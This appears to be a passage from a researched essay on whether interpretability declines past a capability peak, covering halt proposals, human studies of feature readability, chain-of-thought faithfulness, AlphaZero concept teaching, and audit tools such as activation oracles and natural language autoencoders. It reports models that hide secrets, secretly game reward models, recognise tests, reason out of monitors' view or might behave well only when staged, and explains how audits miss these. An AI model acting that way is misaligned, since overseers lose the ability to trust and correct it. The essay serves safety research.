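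The treaty sets its limit in computation, which governments can monitor by tracking chips. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They claim only that nobody can rule out danger before any particular landmark, which is enough for their argument if the worst outcome is human extinction.

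Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait. Inspectors can check fairly easily whether someone is training a new model, but finding out what people are doing with an existing one is much harder. Once a model can cause a catastrophe or largely automate AI research just by running, governments have to police its use as well. They noted that in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence by running alone. That judgement already looks out of date, since Amodei attributes much of the faster progress since the summer of 2026 to AI's part in building its successors. This supports their warning about delay, but it also means their draft, which concentrates on training, may no longer be sufficient.

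The treaty would restrict research too, because better algorithms make a fixed limit on computation less effective. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year, so after three years at that pace a developer could reach the same level with a 27th of the computation. The restricted areas include better training methods for general-purpose AI and more efficient chips. Interpretability isn't named, but a finding that greatly reduced the computation needed for training might fall under the ban. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the treaty's technical body could authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety purposes.

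If AI development halted, interpretability research could continue for years on models that were no longer changing. *Some thoughts on mech interp* says that if developers stopped at the level of Claude 4, Anthropic's 2025 generation of models, researchers might learn much more about those models through interpretability, but that nobody plans to stop there. If each finding took three times as much effort on those models as on models at the peak, the same number of researchers would make as many findings in a 30-year halt as in ten years at the peak. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think it could take decades to understand AI well enough to resume development safely. Before that, they want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop AI development on demand.

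Supporters of a halt would want the capability limit now. They would see no special urgency in finishing interpretability research, since models would not be improving in the meantime. Safety cases would matter mainly in deciding when to lift the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it that include a strong field of alignment research with a record of success over several years and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. The halt would stay in force by default, so a failure to renew a safety case could not leave an unexamined model in use.

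One reply is that researchers would spend those decades studying the wrong models, whose confused abstractions might teach them little about better ones. Amodei made a similar objection to a pause in 2023, but it is weaker now. Nanda, Smith and colleagues already saw hints of scheming and awareness of being tested in 2025 models, so researchers would have much better models to study if development halted today.

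A stronger reply is that governments could set a capability limit according to danger and use interpretability only to choose among the levels below it, so nobody would have to wait for the peak at all costs. But if Häggström and MIRI are right about how close the danger may be, the peak would have little influence on policy, because the danger limit would determine nearly all of it.

### Where the objections conflict

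These objections recommend incompatible things, so they don't form a single case against planning around a peak. Suppose a developer's auditors found 95% of the faults that colleagues had planted in its last model but only 80% in its new, stronger one. Someone persuaded by Hubinger's remark would give the auditors better AI assistants and run the audit again. Someone who shared Nanda's view would ask how much the other safeguards catch, and might accept the lower score. MIRI would have wanted the developer to stop before it trained the new model. Planning around a peak would mean keeping the old model in use until the audit score recovered.

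The sharpest conflict is between Hubinger's remark and the case for a halt. An amplified overseer needs AI assistants that are both capable and trustworthy. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having them in time, because early AGIs may not be able to solve alignment problems quickly. More capable ones would be more dangerous to build and might be neither aligned nor controllable. If so, an assistant capable enough to understand a superintelligence could be as dangerous as the superintelligence. The treaty would prevent anyone from training stronger assistants, but also from training the models people would need them to interpret.

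Nanda and Hubinger disagree less than they seem to. Nanda's pessimism is about what human researchers can achieve with current approaches. He says he can't reason well about thousands of years' worth of interpretability research done by AI, so he doesn't rule out the rise that Hubinger thought plausible. But he would probably set such AIs to work on oversight and control first.

Nanda and MIRI both expect that people won't be able to verify superintelligence with today's methods, and Nanda lists not building it as one option. They disagree about what to do in the meantime. Nanda thinks imperfect safeguards are well worth having for systems short of superintelligence, which could be very dangerous but also extremely useful if people can control them. Scher and colleagues at MIRI consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and would not let developers get close to superintelligence.

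Segerie holds both views. He thinks interpretability can't make dangerous AI safe, and concludes that people should wait a couple of decades and then reconsider. He argues that enough coordination between people would prevent a catastrophe, but no amount of interpretability would do so by itself.

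## Whether the peak can be located before it is passed

A developer that wants to stop near the peak, or to do most of its research before reaching it, has to know roughly where the peak is. Expiring safety cases require less information, because auditors only need to know whether the current model still meets the standard. A decision-maker would at least want to know whether the newest models are easier or harder to understand than earlier ones. Researchers have measured several things relevant to this question, with conflicting results.

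### From handwritten digits to photographs

Olah listed the observations behind his curve in a comment under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* He started with models that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A model with no hidden layer, which connects the pixels directly to the answer, is easy to understand. Each pixel counts for or against each digit, so ten pictures can show the whole model. A model with one hidden layer is very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, are perhaps slightly easier because some of the filters make sense. AlexNet, which classifies photographs, has quite a few neurons that people can interpret, and InceptionV1 seems clearer still.

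Every step in this sequence changes several things at once. The later models are larger and more capable, but they also have different designs and harder, more varied training data. Human-level performance on the task doesn't explain the order either. A network with one hidden layer can read about 98% of MNIST digits correctly, close to human accuracy, yet it is the hardest model on the list to understand.

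The peak's location depends on which of Olah's alternative explanations hold. If small models are hard to read because they memorise quirks of their training data, readability depends on how much data a model has for its size, and a developer could move the peak by collecting more data. If the cause is superposition, larger models may be easier to read, since Olah notes that they sometimes store fewer features that way. The two causes may work together, because a feature that detects one memorised example rarely fires, and networks most readily put rarely used features in superposition. If the pattern is specific to vision models, it doesn't indicate where language models might peak.

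Nanda objects, in a comment quoted in the same post, that tiny image models are really hard to interpret but tiny language models are fairly easy. Single-layer language models are easier than large ones, the reverse of what Olah saw in images. One commenter had found a tiny model that does modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) very clean to interpret, and guessed that words and numbers suit tidy rules, whereas an image model has to use many of its parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. Another commenter defended the curve, arguing that the simple, readable end of the scale for language is something like a model that only counts words, and that every language model since has gone deeper into the curve's valley.

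Both sides accept that larger language models have been harder to interpret so far, but they would draw opposite lessons from the next difficult model. If the decline is a temporary dip, stopping now would leave people with muddled models when clearer ones lie ahead. The field should stop or go back if interpretability has just passed its peak. A falling interpretability score is therefore not enough to act on without knowing why the model has become harder to interpret.

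### Asking people what a feature means

In 2023 Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel used human participants to test whether more capable vision models are more interpretable. Participants saw some images that strongly activated a unit inside a model and some that barely did, then chose which of two new images would also strongly activate it. The researchers tested 80 units in each of nine models and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more interpretable. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found that this test is flawed because participants can often choose correctly by elimination.

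To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried almost no information. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the network ViT-B/32. The 2023 study had ranked ResNet-50 as more interpretable, by 83% to 80%. Relative to these baselines, ViT-B/32 scored higher, by 27 points to 23.

Colin and colleagues then designed two tests that participants could not solve by ruling out wrong answers. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six image models. For each feature, they showed participants nine images that activated it, heatmaps of where it fired, and a synthetic image of what activated it most. In the first test, participants clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to fire. In the second, they described the feature in a few words. The researchers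 used other AI models to score how well each description fitted the images and how closely different people's descriptions agreed. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Model | What it learned from | Locating the feature (chance is 50) | Fit of description (chance is 0.19) | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
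| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. They generally classify images better than the two older models, but all of them scored below ViT-B, the older model of the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that foundation models perform so well partly because they use "superhuman" features, which work for the task but make little sense to people. If so, these features would be an early case of alien abstractions.

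The study doesn't establish this, though, because capability did not reliably predict the scores. The correlation between a model's accuracy at classifying images and how well people could locate its features was −0.48, which could easily be chance. The locality of a feature, meaning how far its activity concentrated on one part of the image, was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was one of the most capable models and one of the most readable foundation models.

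The study does not rule out a peak. With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to pass the usual significance test, so the study could have missed a moderate decline. It could also have missed a rise followed by a fall, because its statistic measures steady change in one direction. If readability rose over the first three models and fell over the last three, the correlation could be close to zero.

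The participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last for locating features and for agreement. Less formal evidence, such as Olah's impression that one model is clearer than another, can be wrong in the same way, even though he looked at his models far more closely than these participants did.

### Written reasoning and model size

For language models, the longest record concerns the faithfulness of written reasoning, meaning how far it reflects what the model computed. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests this by asking a model the same questions with and without a chain of thought. If the answers match, the reasoning probably had little influence on them. The researchers expected larger models' reasoning to be less faithful, since a model that can answer at once doesn't need to reason in words.

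*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), which repeated the test on other models, reports that in the original study the faithfulness of written reasoning began to decline only at 13 billion parameters, so a mid-sized model scored best. This looks like Olah's peak, but the proposed cause is that larger models can answer without writing out their reasoning, not that their concepts are unfamiliar. If that is right, the best size should also depend on the task, because a model may add two numbers without written steps and still need them to add twenty.

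The replication also found a decline in the Llama 2 family, but starting below 7 billion parameters. It found that one version of the unfaithfulness score rose and fell so closely with accuracy that it could hardly be measuring faithfulness separately from accuracy. For example, a model that gets 95% of questions right both with and without reasoning must give the same answer at least 90% of the time, so it would look unfaithful even if it followed its written reasoning at every step. A regulator who used this score to find the peak might find only the size at which the questions become easy for the models.

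*Lie to Me* (2026), a more recent comparison of 12 reasoning models, found almost no relationship between a model's size and how faithful its written reasoning was, as judged by a Claude Sonnet model. Differences in size, measured in parameters used per token, accounted for about 7% of the variation in faithfulness. The two most faithful models scored 89.9% and 84.9%, although one used 37 billion parameters and the other 5.1 billion. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. How developers trained a model evidently mattered more than how big it was.

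None of the 12 was among the strongest models of late 2026, and the recent news about those is worse. Lindsey reports that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI do more of their thinking without writing it out. That could make them harder to monitor even if their internal concepts were becoming clearer.

### Models built around human concepts

The clearest upward trend comes from Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026). Guide Labs sells models designed to be interpretable, so it has a commercial interest in the result. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The company labels its training text with more than 33,000 human concepts. It then adds a module just before the model's output that splits the internal state into these labelled concepts, other concepts the model learns without labels, and a remainder.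 The parts' contributions add up exactly to the score the model gives each possible next word.

The company trained such models over a thousandfold range of computation, and all four of its measures improved with scale. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and kept the discovered concepts more distinct from the labelled ones. Their predictions relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. The learned concepts also matched the meanings of their labels more closely, mainly because of additional training data. The design reduced performance modestly. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

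These results undermine the idea of a single scale of capability along which readability rises and falls. Total computation alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation in Guide Labs' measures, while model size and training data, counted separately, explained between 62% and 94%. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can therefore differ in how readable they are, depending on how the developer divided it between model size and training data.

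They can't show where a peak is, however. The company fitted each measure with a formula of the form

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β)

where C is the computation used in training, e is the level the measure approaches, and A and β are constants estimated from the data. This formula can only rise towards e or only fall towards it. Whatever the data, it can never forecast a turning point, so a projection to larger models assumes that there is no peak. The measures could also miss alien abstractions. If a stronger model came to rely on discovered concepts that nobody can name, the share of each prediction passing through the module could stay high while people understood less of it.

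### Single neurons, from 1.7% to 90%

Estimates of how many neurons people can read have risen sharply since 2023. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about what it did. In 2026, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

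Cammarata credits both better tools and newer models, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the rise. His work on image models separates the two effects a little. People could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret.

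Cammarata also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. A small version has one neuron for cars in general, while a large version has several for particular kinds of car. This counts against Olah's explanation of the valley, at least in vision, because the small models' concepts were coarser but not confused. It also suggests that part of the gain in interpretability from AlexNet to InceptionV1 came from better design. However, Cammarata calls his essay an informal working hypothesis, and he did not judge legibility with blind tests like those Colin and colleagues ran.

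The traditional method describes a neuron by the text that activates it. In Anthropic's November study, Shone and Dunlap instead examined what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John, so the same neuron in the same model seems incoherent by the older method and simple by the newer one.

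*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes two researchers who are unpersuaded by Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, just as someone may know what almost every word in a tax code means and still have no idea how much tax a company owes.

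*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tested the claim about neurons more strictly. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and another model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and simulated them from the descriptions alone, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. These are good measures, but they come from only one model, so they can't show a trend.

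The study by inneratom-ai does track a trend, since it applied one procedure to 23 models. Larger versions of Gemma 3 need more neurons but a smaller share of their total, and this pattern held in all four families of ordinary (dense) models. The size of the effect varied widely, though, and in the Granite family the number of neurons needed rose by a factor of only 1.4.

### When better tools hide a decline

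If tools improve faster than models become harder to understand, scores will keep rising after the peak. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, each new generation of models is 3 points harder to read and each new generation of tools adds 7 points. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools from A's time | 60 | 57 | 54 |
| Tools from B's time | 67 | 64 | 61 |
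| Tools from C's time | 74 | 71 | 68 |

A developer normally tests each new model with the tools it has at the time. It would record 60, 64 and 68 and conclude that its models were becoming easier to understand, although the scores in every row of the table fall. It can see the decline only if it keeps its old models and retests them with the new tools.

People understand model C better than they once understood model A, but with the newest tools they would understand 74% of model A and only 68% of model C. This difference matters to anyone choosing which model to study or where to set a limit. It may not matter for a safety case, because the standard concerns what auditors can find now. The improvement from A to C also depends on the tools continuing to get better. If they stopped improving, people would understand 65% of the next model.

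Applying an old set of tools to each new model can mislead, because researchers develop tools on the models they have, and those tools may fit later models badly for reasons unrelated to capability. The comparison along the bottom row is more convincing because tools made for model C should have an advantage on that model. If they still work better on model A, model A is probably easier to interpret. Even then, the cause could be a change in design or training rather than capability, as with Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1.

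### Five generations to notice

Suppose a developer has dealt with the problem of tools. Suppose also, again with illustrative numbers, that the true score falls by 3 points with each generation of models after the peak, and that each measured score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 5 points. An audit that finds about 80% of planted faults has a standard error of that size if it uses 64 faults.

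The developer compares the newest model with the one at the peak. Both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1

and the difference has to exceed 1.96 × 7.1, or about 13.9 points, to be significant at the usual 95% level. At 3 points per generation, that takes 13.9 / 3 ≈ 4.6 generations, so the developer has to wait for the fifth.

After five generations, the developer has about a 56% chance of seeing a significant fall, because chance errors can shrink the measured gap as well as widen it. It needs seven generations to raise the chance above 80%. Fitting a line through all the scores since the peak raises the chance after five generations to about 71%. But this assumes that the developer knows which model was at the peak. In practice, it would have a series of scores that rose for a while, fluctuated, and perhaps began to fall.

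Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, or about one model every three months. If that rate continues and each model counts as a generation, the developer would notice the decline five generations, or about 15 months, after the peak. If only every second release is a big enough step to count, the delay would be two and a half years. Amodei hopes that slowing development might gain an extra year or two for safety research, and the delay in noticing the decline could use up most of that time.

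A regulator also faces the problem that developers release models at different times. Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was new in early September, which put it between two of Anthropic's releases. The regulator could get more data by combining the companies' scores, but only if all of them ran the same test on models of comparable capability.

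The delay would undermine a capability limit most. By the fifth generation, the true score has fallen by 15 points. Setting the limit at the peak would then mean withdrawing several generations already in use, which is much harder than declining to train the next one.

More testing would reveal the decline sooner. With 400 planted faults instead of 64, the standard error shrinks from 5 points to 2, and the decline becomes significant after two generations. The developer could also act on weaker evidence. If it treated any drop of 6 points as an alarm, the expected drop would reach that threshold after two generations even with the smaller audit. But when nothing had changed, the developer would still get a false alarm about one time in five. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a month of further tests, but not if it stops a training run worth billions of dollars.

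### Looking for unfamiliar concepts directly

Researchers could compare skills within one model instead of waiting for later generations. If Olah's account applies to each skill separately, a model that plays Go far better than people should have stranger concepts for Go than for everyday tasks it does about as well as people. Researchers could write descriptions of both sets of features, test how well the descriptions predict the features' activity, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons, and compare the scores. Both scores would come from the same model and the same tools, so better tools or a new model design could not explain any gap between them.

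Go concepts might be harder to describe than everyday ones at any level of ability. To control for this, researchers would repeat the comparison on a model that plays Go about as well as a strong human. If the gap between Go and everyday concepts is much wider in the superhuman model, that would be some evidence that its extra ability made it harder to read. They should also use strong Go players as readers, since a concept that puzzles a beginner may be familiar to a professional.

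Researchers also have to distinguish confused abstractions from alien ones, because only alien ones suggest that a model is past the peak. Testing whether people improve with practice might separate the two. Suppose people start with a score of 55 at predicting where a feature will fire, when chance is 50. After ten lessons, they might reach only 58 on a confused feature, which has no simple rule to learn, but 85 on an alien one, whose rule is clear once they grasp it. Colin and colleagues' tests could be a starting point, because people can sometimes locate a feature that they can't describe. Across their six models, scores for locating and describing features rose and fell together, so the results give no sign yet of a model whose features people can locate but not describe.

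The number of lessons could also give an earlier warning than the final score. If people needed two lessons to reach 85 on one generation's features, three on the next and five on the one after, the number of lessons would more than double while the final score stayed the same. An auditor who reported only the score would miss this change until the available lessons were no longer enough to reach 85.

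A developer could get some warning before it trains its largest model by training a series of smaller ones with the same method. Guide Labs used this approach to predict four measures for its 8-billion-parameter model. Three predictions were fairly close, and the fourth measure was better than predicted. If readability improved by 5 points with the first doubling in size, then by 3, then by 1, a peak might be near. But scores also flatten as they approach a ceiling, and the small models' results would look the same in either case. The developer would have to test the large model itself to find out, ideally at intervals during training, while there was still time to stop the run.

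## Whether AI tools can keep up understanding where humans cannot

If AI systems can explain stronger systems to people, as Hubinger thought they might, the decline after the peak could come much later or not at all. An AI tool would have to find out what a model computes and then explain it to a person who may lack the concept. It could find the right answer and still fail to explain it, just as a tax lawyer can understand a contract and leave the client baffled.

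### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

The most direct evidence on conveying unfamiliar concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself the game and became far stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that the program had learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

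AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rated worse, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger all along the preferred line. Mathematically, they searched for the simplest vector v for which

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a worse line. The "simplest" v is the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Each v is a candidate concept, a possible reason for AlphaZero's plan. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training disagreed about the best move.

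They then tested whether a weaker player could learn each candidate concept. This student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions, tested it on the rest, and compared its improvement with the improvement from training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Another filter, which kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, removed 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both.

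Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each attempted four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
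| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 46%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The published table lists 7 of 15 for the last player, but the paper's percentages fit 7 of 16.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is small. They had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the players may have learned in part to look for strange moves in general. The filters also favoured concepts that a weaker program could pick up from examples, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

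In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a more advanced square, which provoked Black into moving a pawn near the king, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The small weakness this created makes it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without that weakness, White would be losing. The grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural", and improved from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

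The researchers describe the concept only tentatively, and concede that it may not be clear what its examples have in common. The player had partly learned to use a concept that nobody could state. That is enough to win more games, but a safety inspector has to say what a model is doing and whether it is dangerous.

### What chess leaves open

Chess is easy to teach this way because the rules never change, a strong program can determine whether a move was good, and champions already have concepts close to the new ones. AlphaZero also had no incentive to mislead anyone. An inspector trying to learn an AI's concepts for influencing people might have none of these advantages.

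David Manheim, who works on AI risk, has asked whether people can understand superhuman thought in every domain. People can mostly follow superhuman chess because it is still chess, but he is unsure whether they could follow superhuman social manipulation or treatments for ageing. One reply cites chess endgame databases, which contain wins some 50 moves long that computers found by checking every possibility. There is probably no short explanation of why such a win works. Manheim answered that these wins come from exhaustive search rather than greater intelligence, and that such a search isn't feasible in fields with far more possibilities. Someone else argued that discoveries in those fields depend on good rules of thumb, which people could probably learn if the AI wanted to teach them.

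The answer may also depend on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that a better system for recognising dogs would probably still use the same features people do, because there may be no better ones. But physicists have often replaced their basic concepts with more useful ones, and an AI that surpassed them would probably keep doing so. If so, people inspecting a model might recognise its concepts of everyday objects but find its scientific concepts very strange.

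Even in chess, human concepts seem to become harder to detect in a strong network's deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain unfamiliar concepts, or familiar ones in a form the test could not detect.

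### From labelling features to running audits

Automated interpretability uses AI to find out what other AI models compute. In its simplest form, a language model reads the passages on which a single feature is most active and writes a label for that feature. Researchers can test the label as Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons. This works for millions of features, but someone still has to combine the labels into an account of what the model was doing.

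An activation oracle takes a model's activations, the numbers inside the network at a given moment, along with a written question, and answers the question directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built one by training a copy of the model they wanted to study on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle had to describe the instructions the original model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or guessed the words just before or after the ones whose activations it was given.

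The researchers then tried the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models hinted at a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For secret instructions hidden in code, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a safety test of publicly released oracles in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

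An oracle also depends on someone asking the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool at Anthropic that needs no question. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a short text, and another copy uses only that text to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The score is

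1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Text descriptions of a model's activations have helped to explain real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began, which led researchers to training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs in the descriptions that the model had identified its input as a test. These signs appeared on 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations.

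An AI agent can use these tools to run a whole audit, including questioning the model, inspecting activations, testing its own hypotheses and writing a report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly aimed for high scores from its reward model. Human teams had audited the same version in 2025. Without access to the training data, the agent uncovered the model's motive in only 12–15% of attempts with the new tool and less than 3% without it. Automated audits had done much better at flagging misaligned versions of Claude, which is an easier task than explaining why a model misbehaves.

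### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested such tools on faults that had arisen in ordinary training. They collected odd behaviour that models produced on realistic prompts, most of them from real user conversations. Google's Gemma 3, for example, misread a function that returned random numbers from 2 to 11, and gave its range as 2 to 9. The function's two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to one.

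The researchers asked AI agents to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions, even when the researchers tried agents from three companies and had an AI system spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

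The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Among cases where an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's explanations explicitly included the causal connection only 0.6% of the time. Planted quirks are easier to find than natural causes because they often appear as concepts unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word nobody has mentioned, while natural causes are usually already in the prompt. In all four published cases reviewed, including the replies in Russian, a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, but a Claude Opus model could guess it from a description of the behaviour alone.

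Better tools may close part of this gap. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let the tool read many layers at once and draw on earlier parts of the text. They also added a short final phase of training in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. The changes raised the tool's scores on most of their tests, but did not make it better at inferring a blog author's age or at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The hint test again concerns causes, and the researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

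In one comparison, the small open model Qwen3-8B identified an essay writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, so the tool brought out knowledge that the model could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone, which suggests that a strong assistant may not need to look inside a weak model to work out what it could know. No stronger assistant is available, however, when the model being inspected is the strongest one.

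### Five links between a model and its reader

When nobody can check an explanation, people have to trust the explainer. Suppose a purchasing model recommends a supplier, and an AI report concludes that it did so because it expects the supplier's own AI to return the favour. One tool extracted the features, a second labelled them, and a third worked out how they interact. An agent then wrote up the findings, and another model translated them into terms the purchasing manager knows. If each of these five links is faithful 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is faithful is

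0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Nearly one in four reports goes wrong at some step, although every tool looks reliable when tested separately. After interpretability peaks, the last step would probably be the first to become less reliable, because familiar words would fit the model's concepts less and less well.

The tools' own quality scores don't solve this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their explanations made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that an explanation contains enough information to recreate the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well reconstruction can separate true explanations from false ones. The true explanation scored higher than explanations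 of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than fluent explanations of the same activation with one to four false claims only 56–64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Changes to training may help. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the tool to model the range of activations that fit an explanation instead of a single one, which curbed the growth of made-up claims. For now, Anthropic's researchers read the explanations for general themes and try to confirm them by other methods. They give more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text because these are more often true.

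### When a check breaks the chain

The manager can bypass all five links if the report makes a prediction that anyone can test. She could, for example, tell the model that the supplier has no AI and see whether its recommendation changes. Suppose tests like this expose 80% of wrong reports and never reject a right one. Out of 1,000 reports, 774 are right and 226 are wrong, and the tests miss about 45 of the wrong ones. About 94% of the reports that pass are then right, compared with 77% of all reports.

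Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it and checking whether the model's behavior changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to describe a mouse. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended in about half of the attempts. In another test, the model gave even numbers because its instructions rewarded them, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers more often, and a random change to its activations had less effect. These results are evidence that the explanations captured something the model was using.

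A check is worth little if a false explanation would probably pass it too. Suppose the manager changes the prompt and the model chooses another supplier because the new wording drew attention to prices. The test would then seem to confirm the wrong motive. A careful tester would make several edits to the prompt, including some that should have no effect if the explanation is right.

Some explanations cannot be tested safely. Karvonen and colleagues point out that interpretability tools are most valuable where no other method can check their output, as when researchers want to know whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected what it did. A claim about what a model would do after gaining control of a data centre would be even harder to check, because nobody could safely run the experiment and the model might recognise a staged version and behave well. In such cases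 the manager's 77% stays at 77%, or lower if the links are less reliable than assumed.

### Explainers with the same blind spots

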